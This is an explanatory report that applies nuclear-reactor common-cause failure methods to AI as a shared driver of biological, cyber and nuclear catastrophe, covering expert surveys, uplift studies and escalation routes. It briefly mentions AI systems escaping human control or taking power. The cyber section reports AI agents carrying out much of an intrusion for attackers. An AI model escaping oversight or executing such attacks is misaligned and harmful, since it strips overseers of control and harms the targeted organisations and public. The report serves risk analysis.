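# Modelling advanced AI as a common cause of biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophe

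## What common-cause failure is and why it is applied to AI

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail within a short period because of a shared cause. Nuclear engineers developed methods for dealing with these failures because reactors rely on redundancy. A plant has several pumps, valves and generators for the same job, so that one can break without harm. This protects poorly against a fire or a faulty maintenance procedure that disables all of them at once.

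Several policy groups now make a similar point about advanced artificial intelligence. Governments have mostly handled biological attack, cyberattack and nuclear war as separate problems, with separate agencies and treaties. If the same AI systems make all three more likely, the chance of more than one happening in the same period can be higher than the product of the separate estimates, and a measure that acts on AI itself could lower all three risks. Methods developed for nuclear plants offer a way to calculate these effects. Much of the difficulty in applying them to AI is that they were designed for hardware that fails often enough to leave a record, and there is no such record for worldwide catastrophes.

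### How engineers estimate the risk of a reactor

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the ways a system can fail and estimates how likely each failure is and how bad its consequences would be. Multiplying each consequence by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss, but this single total can hide a rare catastrophe among many small accidents.

Analysts rely mainly on two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows it forward in time. It splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails, until every path ends in a safe reactor or a damaged one. A fault tree starts with one failure, such as "no cooling water reaches the core", and works backward to the smaller failures that could produce it. The analyst joins these with an OR gate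 if any one of them would be enough, or an AND gate if all of them must happen together. Analysts use the fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branches of the event tree.

Shared causes introduce errors into the calculation at AND gates, and three terms are needed to explain why. The marginal probability of an event is its probability regardless of whether the other events happen. The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all happen. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that some condition holds. For two events A and B, the joint probability is always the marginal probability of A times the conditional probability of B given A. If learning that A has happened leaves the probability of B unchanged, the two events are independent, and the analyst can multiply their marginal probabilities to get the joint probability. If the events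 are not independent, multiplying the marginal probabilities gives the wrong answer.

### Two pumps

A reactor might have two identical cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone. If each pump fails to start once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that 10% of each pump's failures come from causes that stop both pumps. Shared causes then strike with probability 0.0001 per demand, and each pump fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.0009. The plant loses both pumps if a shared cause strikes or if two separate failures happen to fall together:

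0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001008

That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the first figure. The separate failures account for less than 1% of it, and the shared causes for the rest.

Each pump's marginal probability of failure is still one in 1,000 per demand, so an engineer who tested the pumps one at a time would notice nothing odd. But the conditional probability that the second pump has failed, given that the first has, is now about one in ten, rather than the one in 1,000 it would be if the failures were independent.

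The usual remedies are also much less effective. If the shared causes stop a third pump as well, a plant with three pumps still loses all its cooling about once in 10,000 demands, rather than the one in a billion expected if the pumps failed independently. Better pumps hardly help either. Halving the rate of separate failures lowers the chance of losing both pumps by roughly 0.6%, while halving the rate of shared ones nearly halves it.

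### Common causes, cascades and coincidences

Two pumps might stop on the same afternoon because of a common-cause failure, a cascade or a coincidence. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables both pumps, as when mechanics fill both with the wrong grade of oil and both seize. In a cascade, one failure brings about the next, as when a seal bursts on one pump and the spray shorts the other's motor. In a coincidence, the failures are unrelated, as when a bearing wears out in one pump and a breaker trips in the other an hour later. Multiplying the pumps' individual failure probabilities gives the right probability for a coincidence.

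The logbook entry could be the same in every case, but we can tell the cases apart by asking what would have prevented both failures. If someone had saved the pump with the burst seal, the other pump would have kept running. Saving one of the pumps with bad oil would not have helped the other, but using the right oil would have saved both. If the two failures were a coincidence, no single change like these would have prevented both. The remedies also differ. A wall between the pumps stops the spray but doesn't protect them from bad oil. A spare pump helps if two pumps fail by coincidence, but is little help if all three are filled from the same bad delivery.

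The same distinctions apply to catastrophes. If one group used an AI system to prepare both a biological and a cyber attack, the two attacks would have a common cause. A cyberattack on a missile-warning system that led to a nuclear launch would be a cascade, and could happen without AI. A laboratory accident and an unrelated border crisis in the same year would be a coincidence. These categories can overlap, since AI might make the first step of a cascade more likely.

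### Root causes and coupling factors

NUREG/CR-5485, an American guide to modelling common-cause failures in reactors, separates a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic reason a component failed. The coupling factor is the shared feature that exposes several components to the same cause.

Miscalibrated valves illustrate the difference between a root cause and a coupling factor. A plant has four relief valves, each of which should open when the pressure reaches a set level. A technician calibrates all four in one afternoon with a gauge that reads low, so every valve opens too late. The root cause is the faulty gauge. The coupling factor is the calibration routine, in which one person uses the same gauge on all four valves in one afternoon.

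A plant manager can address either the root cause or the coupling. Replacing the gauge removes this root cause, but a fault in the next gauge could still affect all the valves. Having different technicians calibrate the valves in different weeks, each with a separate gauge, weakens the coupling. A technician could still miscalibrate a valve, but four bad valves at once would be much less likely. A shared design, supplier or room is also a coupling factor, and may not appear on a diagram of pipes and wires.

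### Browns Ferry and after

The nuclear industry learned from a fire that safety systems can fail together when they share a space. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Cables for supposedly separate safety systems ran close together, and one reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling systems. Its operators kept the core under water with pumps meant for other purposes. The coupling factor was the route that the cables shared.

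In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a simple way to include such dependence in a risk assessment. His beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with identical components, which is 10% in the two-pump example. More elaborate formulas followed. *Common-Cause Component Group Modeling Issues in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a conference paper, says that common-cause failures were recognised as significant contributors to reactor risk in the 1980s, and describes a series of official guidance documents from the end of that decade to the early 2000s.

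Regulators now use this idea to judge ordinary faults. When inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) find that poor practice has harmed one component, the agency's analysts also adjust the probability that the same practice could have disabled every redundant component in the group. They do this because, as with the two pumps, one failure is evidence about the rest. The NRC reports in NUREG-2225 that, in its experience, this added potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of a fault's significance.

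### The claim about AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, calls the AI version of this idea "convergence". In *AI Convergence*, it uses the term for AI's capacity to amplify the risks of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies. It objects that policy thinkers have usually examined each technology in isolation, assuming that the threats interact very little.

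Angela Kellett makes the claim most directly in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation is a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists in 1945, and Kellett came to the subject from nuclear non-proliferation. Kellett argues that AI adds a new danger, that people might lose control of a highly capable system, and also changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". An assessment that covered only loss of control would miss how AI changes those existing risks.

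Kellett was summing up an 18-month project whose main output was the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). That report uses a rule of thumb from national security, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat means who might do harm and what they can do, vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence means the damage that would follow. AI may raise all three at once by making attackers more capable and systems more opaque, and by leaving less time to respond. Because the terms are multiplied, a 20% rise in each would increase the risk by about 73%. This can happen within a single domain, but the common-cause argument adds that the same AI capabilities can affect the risk in biology, cyber operations and nuclear stability.

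The Federation of American Scientists drew on workshops attended by more than 300 people, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which already held that the risks converge. Such workshops are good at finding plausible mechanisms, but they cannot measure how strongly the risks move together, which is what a beta factor expresses for pumps. Estimates of that strength also depend on what one expects of AI. The report describes one camp that regards AI as overhyped and should therefore expect weak coupling. A second camp sees a powerful but manageable technology, which would connect the risks by giving many people new abilities. For those who expect AI systems to act on their own, the systems themselves could become a shared source of threat.

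Nuclear guidance deals with plant hardware, so applying its terms to AI is an analogy, in which the three catastrophes take the place of the components. The coupling factor is generality. One model can help with biology, code and planning, so a flaw in its safeguards may matter in several domains. A root cause might be the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, or a release with poor safeguards. Securing the weights against theft would remove one root cause but not the coupling factor.

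The shared cause in the two-pump example was a shock, a single event that can bring about several failures at once, such as a flood in the pump room. A shared cause can also act gradually. Damp in the room, for example, corrodes both pumps and makes each more likely to fail, though perhaps months apart. Much of what the Federation of American Scientists describes resembles the damp. Wider access to capable AI could make a pandemic and a cyberattack both more likely without setting them off in the same week. Damp also raises the marginal probability of each failure, whereas the two-pump calculation held those fixed and changed only the probability that both pumps fail.

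### Existential risk factors and great-power war

The philosopher Toby Ord had already described something like the damp room in *The Precipice* (2020). *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses his definition. An existential risk factor is anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor is anything that decreases it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. Most biological, cyber or nuclear disasters would be less severe, but the same reasoning applies to them.

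In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord explained that people who study these dangers tend to treat each one separately, such as asteroids or pandemics. While writing the book, Ord increasingly noticed conditions that affect several of these dangers and raise the total risk, even if they could not end humanity by themselves. One example is climate change, which concerns Ord more as a strain on international cooperation than as a direct threat. Ord considers an AI system that escapes human control a direct risk, while mass unemployment from automation might be a risk factor, because it could destabilise governments that have other dangers to manage.

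Ord's main example is war between great powers. Ord told Fitch that ruling out such a war over the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk. Ord's book puts the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war would account for about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. Both of Ord's estimates are personal judgements and are not meant to be precise.

The estimate usefully compares the overall risk with the risk if no great-power war occurs. But learning that the great powers will stay at peace for a century would also be evidence that they get on well and manage other dangers together. Some of the estimated one-tenth reduction in risk may come from that cooperation. In that case, a policy that prevented war without improving relations would reduce risk by less than the figure implies. An estimate of how much risk would vanish in a world without advanced AI has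 the same weakness.

Great-power conflict also shows that one risk factor can lead to catastrophe by several routes. Tension does harm even without war, since rivals cooperate less on pandemics and spend more on dangerous weapons. Tension is then a common cause, a single condition that raises several risks. A war could itself be the catastrophe, most obviously if it went nuclear. A war that civilisation survived might also leave it too weak to withstand a later pandemic, which would be a cascade. Analysts who combine these routes into a single "effect of conflict" will struggle to say what an arms treaty, for example, would achieve.

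Tension is the hardest of these to quantify, because it is debatable whether it raises or lowers the risk. Fear of war leads states to build defences as well as weapons. A divided world may also avoid making the same mistake everywhere. Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had copied the policy of one that handled it badly. Nuclear engineers would call such differences in policy "diversity", which is a standard defence against common-cause failure.

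AI can both raise and lower these risks. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a system that helps defenders find software flaws may also help attackers exploit them faster, and Ord's book allows for factors that raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another. A model of all three risks therefore needs a more precise variable than "more AI". The AI condition, the shared state of the world on which those risks depend, has to include how capable the systems are, who can use them and how well developers safeguard them.

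## Defining the catastrophes so that none is counted twice

The AI condition describes what the three catastrophes have in common. Each catastrophe also needs a definition strict enough for an analyst to classify any given disaster. Few published estimates use definitions this strict, because most come from people who wanted to rank dangers, and a ranking can still be useful if some of its entries overlap.

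Double counting is a bigger problem in a model of shared causes, because it inflates the total risk and also makes the risks seem more closely linked than they are. If an analyst enters an AI-designed pandemic under both "pandemics" and "AI misuse", the model records two catastrophes in the same year with the same cause, which is the pattern a common-cause failure would produce.

### Severity, time horizon and baseline

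An analyst has to decide how bad an event must be before it counts. One argument for a high threshold, such as human extinction, is that nobody could recover from such a loss. But humans have never gone extinct, so there is no record to check an estimate against. Many wars and epidemics have killed more than 100,000 people, so a forecaster who uses that lower threshold can at least start from how often they happened. However, the lower threshold also includes disasters from which the world would recover within a few years.

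Estimates of the chance of catastrophe fall steeply as the threshold for counting one rises. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for a project run by MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level between late 2025 and late 2030. Forecasting tournaments with a threshold near 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since subject experts often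 give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do.

The survey's definition also treats 1 million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, which values each life at $100,000, while US regulators use figures above $10 million. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. So the survey rated gradual losses, such as those from fraud, alongside sudden disasters, whereas a common-cause model needs events that can be dated.

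No single bar suits all three domains. A cyberattack could cost hundreds of billions of dollars while directly killing few people, so a bar set only in deaths would exclude most cyber catastrophes. The running example uses these definitions, which are illustrative:

- A biological catastrophe is an epidemic, started by people on purpose or by accident, that kills more than 100,000.
- A cyber catastrophe is an attack that does more than $100 billion of damage.
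- A nuclear catastrophe is the explosion of one or more nuclear weapons, killing more than 100,000 people.

Events that just clear these bars are not equally bad. Anyone who wants an expected loss must still estimate the harm from each.

Time horizons vary as much as thresholds. The MIT survey covers the next five years, while Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover a century. A constant annual risk of 1.5% compounds to about 7% over five years and 68% over 75 years, but a constant rate is a poor assumption for a technology that changes from month to month. A short horizon makes it easier to predict what AI will be like, though it can miss slow effects such as the decay of arms treaties.

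The length of the period also determines which catastrophes count as happening together. Suppose two independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance that both happen in a particular year is one in 10,000, but the chance that both happen at some point in a century is about 40%. The running example uses a one-year period and counts each event only in the year it begins, so a three-year pandemic is counted once.

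To estimate how much risk AI adds, an analyst also needs a baseline. A world without any AI is a clean comparison, but it is hard to picture now that so many people and companies rely on AI. A world without further AI progress is closer to what forecasters know. That baseline needs a date, because a forecast made in 2022 already includes the AI of that year. It also has to cover access and safeguards, because even if the best systems stopped improving, more people would learn to use them, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

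The MIT survey used two scenarios: "business as usual", which assumes no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", which assumes cost-effective ones. Neither supplies this baseline, because neither assumes that AI stops improving. The difference between the experts' answers for the two scenarios shows what they expect from precautions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that even this comparison is imprecise, because they described the scenarios briefly and experts may have pictured different policies.

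### Filing by outcome, with the cause as a label

A pandemic that someone designs with an AI system could go under "pandemics", its outcome, or "AI misuse", its cause. Filing by cause suits AI developers and regulators, who want to know how much of the danger comes from the systems they control. It also draws attention to new mechanisms that a specialist in epidemics might leave out.

Outcomes are easier to observe than causes. Hospitals would know about an epidemic long before investigators knew whether the person behind it had used a chatbot, if they ever found out. A disaster also tends to have several causes. An attack might need a capable AI model, a careless DNA supplier and a government distracted by war, and if catastrophes were classified by cause, there would be no reason to file it under one of these rather than another.

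A common-cause model works better if it classifies each catastrophe by outcome and records the cause as a label. An AI-assisted pandemic then counts as one biological catastrophe, labelled "AI used" and perhaps also "wartime". An analyst can add up the outcomes, allowing for any that occur together, and report the share with a particular label. Adding the shares for different labels would count some events more than once, since one event can have several labels.

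A catastrophe labelled "AI used" might have happened without AI. Once most people use AI for ordinary work, most attackers will have used it too, including some who would have succeeded without it. Working out how many catastrophes AI adds therefore requires a comparison with the baseline.

Some cases don't fit neatly when catastrophes are classified by outcome. The running example excludes natural pandemics because AI has little influence on how they begin, but investigators can't always settle where an outbreak came from, as the dispute over Covid-19 shows. The example also has no category for an AI system that takes power without causing a biological, cyber or nuclear catastrophe, so a complete account of AI risk would need a fourth outcome.

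The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which reported in October 2026, classifies some threats by cause and others by outcome. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists all 17. The Commission considers two capable of causing human extinction by 2100. One is malicious AI, including its use to create new biological weapons, and the other is nuclear conflict followed by famine. The other 15 threats include "naturally occurring pandemics".

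The word "naturally" excludes AI-made pandemics from the pandemic entry, so it doesn't overlap with the malicious AI entry. But a pandemic engineered without AI has no obvious place on the list. The line between malicious AI and nuclear conflict is less clear, since a war that began because someone used AI to fake a missile warning could go under either.

The Commission's odds don't quite match its categories either. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the Commission gave two estimates of the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100, both from a 2022 forecasting tournament: 0.4% from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 3% from AI specialists. "AI-driven" extinction is broader than malicious use, since it could also include a system that escaped human control. An analyst who used the 3% as the risk from misuse would be including other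 dangers in that figure.

The Lancet Commission measures most of the threats on its list by years of healthy life lost. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the figure for each of these threats is the gap between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario from 2025 to 2100. The list deliberately mixes diseases, risk factors and social conditions. Obesity and high blood pressure are separate entries, but obesity often leads to high blood pressure, so the same stroke can count under both. Dockrill notes that the researchers calculated each burden separately and that adding them together would over-count. The list can still help governments set priorities, but these figures are not probabilities and can't go into a common-cause model as they stand.

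### Categories that overlap

In the MIT survey, experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual, and "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" a 21.0% chance. Adding these to get a 42.5% chance of either would count any catastrophe that fits both categories twice.

Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote why this would be wrong. The weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The capabilities category covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, through systems pursuing the wrong goals, or by accident. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both.

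The published averages don't show how much the two categories overlap. If every catastrophe in the weapons category also belonged in the capabilities category, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%. If the categories were separate and independent, it would be about 38%. It could reach 42.5% only if the two kinds never happened in the same five years. Even this range is approximate, because experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the two averages may come from rather different groups.

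Adding the probabilities of all 18 risks in the survey, at 10% each, gives an impossible 180%. Treating them as independent gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, which seems more reasonable but has no better basis. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability from the 18 results. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

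Summaries can easily omit that caution. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* lists the 21.5% and the 21% one after the other without mentioning the overlap. It also opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", although a loss of more than $100 billion would meet the survey's definition even if nobody died.

The 21% also can't be used as the marginal probability of any one of the three catastrophes. It combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical, nuclear and other weapons, and there is no way to separate them using the survey.

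Reactor analysts have made a similar mistake. They sort components into groups that the same cause could disable. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reports that some analysts put the same backup diesel generators into several groups to avoid underestimating the danger. The models of one two-reactor plant with five generators had seven overlapping groups, including all five generators, each reactor's own pair, and each pair plus the spare. A single shared failure could therefore enter the total several times. The paper proposes one group in each reactor's model, made up of that reactor's two generators and the spare.

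### Estimates that already include AI

Suppose an expert forecast that already accounts for AI puts the annual chance of a biological catastrophe at 1.5%. An analyst who worries that biologists overlook AI adds a separate 1.2% for AI-enabled biological attack. The model now shows a biological risk of 2.7%.

But the 1.2 percentage points were already in the forecast. Without further AI progress the risk would have been 0.3%, and the correct sum is:

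0.3% + 1.2% = 1.5%

The false total is 80% too high. The faulty model also undersells AI safeguards. If safeguards could remove AI's whole contribution, the analyst would delete the 1.2% line and report a remaining risk of 1.5%, when the true remainder is 0.3%. (Analysts can count the benefits of a safeguard twice as well, which matters when they compare measures.)

It's often hard to tell whether a published estimate accounts for AI. A forecast from 2015 probably includes little effect from it. A forecaster estimating the chance of a pandemic in 2026 probably has AI in mind, but may not know how much it affected the estimate. The safest approach is to ask the same forecaster for two estimates, one assuming AI stays at the baseline and one assuming it develops as the forecaster expects.

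Ord's estimates show how hard it can be to work this out afterwards. *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence" and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord's discussion of AI focuses on a system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions the threat of people deliberately misusing very powerful AI, but doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes it. It is also unclear whether that figure includes AI that makes nuclear war more likely by unsettling the strategies of nuclear states.

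If the 1 in 10 includes misuse, a pandemic designed with AI could be in both estimates. The overlap can't exceed the smaller figure, so the combined risk is between 10% and 13.3%. That difference is modest, given Ord's caution that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The ambiguity is more serious for a common-cause model, which is meant to measure the link between AI and pandemics. The 1 in 30 is the risk without AI's help if Ord counted AI-designed pandemics only under AI, but the risk with AI's help if he counted them under pandemics. An analyst who guesses wrong will either count AI's effect on pandemics twice or leave it out.

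### A cause counted again in the dependence parameter

A generic dependence parameter, such as Fleming's beta factor, covers every cause that makes components fail together. For pumps, these might include floods, bad oil and causes that nobody identified. An analyst who also gives one of these causes its own event in the fault tree counts it twice.

The reactor guide NUREG/CR-5485 has a rule to prevent double counting. A model's common-cause events should include only causes that the analyst has not modelled explicitly.

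In the two-pump example, shared causes had a probability of 0.0001 per demand. Suppose maintenance records show that bad oil accounts for 0.00004 of this, and the analyst adds bad oil to the fault tree as a separate event. The probability for the remaining shared causes must then fall to 0.00006. If the analyst leaves it at 0.0001, the total for shared causes is about 0.00014, 40% too high.

AI's influence can also be counted twice. Suppose experts say that a cyber catastrophe would be three times as likely in a year that also had a biological one. Their reasons might include international tension and AI. A biological attack would be a sign that AI systems were more capable, or their safeguards weaker, than people had thought. If the analyst adds an AI condition to the model and also applies the full factor of three, the model counts AI's influence once in the condition and again in the factor.

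The experts need a narrower question: at a given level of AI capability, access and safeguards, how much would a biological catastrophe change the chance of a cyber one? Their answer would cover only the dependence that those AI conditions don't explain. This is hard to answer because people don't naturally separate the effect of AI from their other reasons for linking the two catastrophes.

Analysts trying to avoid double counting can also leave a catastrophe out altogether. A biosecurity team might leave AI to the AI specialists, who leave pandemics to the biosecurity team, so that neither counts an AI-designed pandemic. The NRC paper accepts a smaller gap of this kind. It generally leaves a spare generator out of the main group if its design is different enough to need separate reliability data. It acknowledges that this may understate the risk, since the same maintenance practices or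 surroundings could affect both kinds of generator, and advises analysts to treat the omission as an uncertainty.

### One event in several domains

Suppose a cyberattack corrupts a missile-warning system and a nuclear exchange follows. Cyber specialists might list this as a cyber catastrophe, and nuclear specialists would certainly list it as a nuclear one. Under the definitions in the running example, the count depends on what the cyberattack did by itself. If it did little damage beyond the false alarm, there was one nuclear catastrophe, with "cyberattack" as a label. If it also shut down power grids and did more than $100 billion of damage that way, there were two catastrophes, one cyber and one nuclear.

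In that second case the event belongs in both marginal probabilities. To find the chance of at least one catastrophe, the analyst must subtract the overlap:

P(cyber or nuclear) = P(cyber) + P(nuclear) − P(both)

The same problem arises at nuclear sites with several reactors. Traditionally, analysts assessed each reactor largely on its own. At a site with two reactors, each might suffer core damage once in 10,000 years on average. That rate includes accidents that damage both reactors, which happen once in 100,000 years. Adding the two rates gives 2 accidents per 10,000 years, but this counts each double accident twice. The correct figure is 1.9 accidents per 10,000 years.

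The error is small because most of these accidents affect only one reactor. If every accident damaged both, adding the two reactors' accident rates would give twice the true rate. The sum correctly gives the average number of damaged reactors, but it doesn't show how often both are damaged at once, when the same staff and equipment have to deal with two emergencies.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant with six reactors, and left only one of its emergency diesel generators working. The flood was a common cause of three reactor meltdowns. An analyst who added up single-reactor results would count this one accident as three. The accident also cascaded from one reactor to another. Hydrogen from reactor 3 travelled through shared ventilation pipes into reactor 4's building and exploded there, even though reactor 4 had no fuel in it at the time.

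Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency on multi-unit assessment covers the site as a whole and distinguishes accidents at one reactor from accidents at several. Analysts can then add the two without counting any accident twice, but they still need to know how often reactors fail together. That is difficult to learn from the records because, according to the NRC paper, analysts code common-cause failures separately for each reactor and have to compare reports to infer that a failure crossed between reactors.

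Some NRC models include shared failures of generators and water pumps across reactors, and in some assessments these failures became the largest source of risk. The agency is concerned that the models may overstate the dependence between reactors, because they use dependence parameters taken from components within a single reactor. Leaving out shared failures would understate it, because a reactor could then appear able to use a neighbour's generators when the same fault had disabled them too.

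Biological, cyber and nuclear specialists also work largely from separate records. If the same event appears in two sets of records, an analyst who combines them has to notice the duplicate.

### An audit list

An analyst can check for these errors before combining any estimates:

- Write the severity threshold, the period and the AI baseline next to every figure.
- Pick a few specific disasters, such as an AI-designed pandemic during a war, and check where each one goes.
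- Find out whether each domain estimate already allows for AI. If it does, don't add a separate line for AI.
- Take every cause that the model includes explicitly out of the general dependence parameter.
- Subtract joint events before reporting the chance of at least one catastrophe.
- Look for disasters that have no place in the model, such as a pandemic that someone engineered without AI.

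## Tracing how AI reaches biological, cyber and nuclear risks

Before reactor analysts estimate how often components fail together, they look for the coupling factors that link them. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes this search as an essential part of the analysis. The equivalent for AI is to trace a route from AI to each catastrophe and then identify the parts the routes share.

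Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes such routes as a hazard, such as a model with biological capabilities, that leads to an event, such as the release of a pathogen, and then to a consequence, such as mass deaths. Every link needs its own evidence because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, support for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. For example, a model's high score on a virology exam is evidence about the hazard, but only weak evidence about whether anyone could use the model to start an epidemic.

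### Biology: help for people who already intend harm

AI could raise biological risk mainly by helping people who want to cause an epidemic but lack the skill. It could help them plan the work and solve problems in the laboratory. Experts might also use AI to design a pathogen that doesn't occur in nature. AI could also make accidents more likely if it leads more laboratories to attempt risky experiments, and the running example's definition includes accidental epidemics.

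AI gives novices the most help with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of tasks. According to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the study's samples were small, with 10 people without scientific backgrounds for the written questions and 47 people with technical backgrounds for the programming tasks.

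The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. But more of the people with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

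This trial is good evidence that practical skill was still a barrier in 2025. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people finished the core sequence. The results are compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three-quarters. The models are also more than a year old, and the participants worked alone. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. But the trial used models without their usual safety filters, so the public versions might have helped less.

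Developers have begun to act on the possibility of uplift. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models handle biological requests, reports that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell below its threshold for helping experts develop new ones.

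Biological design tools work differently from chatbots. Evo 2, for example, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design 16 viable viruses that infect bacteria, but they found no published study in which a new, AI-designed human pathogen worked in laboratory tests. An attacker would also need to obtain materials, produce the agent and spread it. DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, but they often screen for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, which an AI-designed sequence may lack.

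### Cyber: finding and exploiting flaws at scale

A cyberattacker has to find a flaw, exploit it, move through the network and then steal or damage something. AI can speed up each step and attack many targets in parallel, without the laboratory work that slows the development of biological weapons.

Views on what AI can do alone have had to change quickly. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of experts, found that fully autonomous cyberattacks were still limited. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* explains that the panel had seen AI agents lose track of their progress and fail to recover from simple errors.

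*How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) reports that an attacker compromised about 400 million records in an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker gave tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and left them to work out the steps. Lee also describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, some of which ran critical infrastructure. The group used a lead AI agent to divide the work among other agents, and found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment within a month.

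These cases show that AI can carry out much of an intrusion, but doing $100 billion of damage would take much more than stealing records. NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017 that analysts often rank as the most costly on record, did an estimated $10 billion. An attacker would have to disable many organisations for long enough that backups and manual workarounds couldn't make up the loss, and differences between their networks make that harder. Motive has also been a barrier, since criminals usually want to be paid and states may fear retaliation. AI could weaken that barrier by giving advanced skills to groups that simply want to cause damage.

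### Nuclear: warning, time and hidden forces

The nuclear routes mostly involve states that already have nuclear weapons. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke outline six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely. They considered this more dangerous than swarms of autonomous drones. They thought such swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, because existing weapons of mass destruction could do the same harm for less money.

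One route to nuclear catastrophe is decision support. An AI system that interprets radar and satellite data might report an attack that isn't happening, and officers under pressure might trust it. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. An officer who had learned to rely on an AI system might not have questioned the warning.

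AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. If AI speeds up conventional fighting, a government may feel it must act before it can check a warning. An attacker could make this worse by using AI to break into command systems or feed them false information.

The last route concerns second-strike forces, the weapons a country expects to survive a nuclear attack so that it can retaliate. Submarines and mobile launchers survive by being hard to find. An AI system that combined data from many sensors might find them. A country that feared losing them this way might launch earlier in a crisis, even if the system didn't work.

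Most of the evidence for these routes is expert opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners from April to July 2026. Half found the use of AI in nuclear command and communications concerning, while 21% viewed it positively. The most common worries were mistaken or ambiguous warnings and too much trust in automation, at 62% each. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and many respondents had worked for the US government, so it isn't a neutral sample of world opinion. Concern about a route also doesn't show how often it would lead to war.

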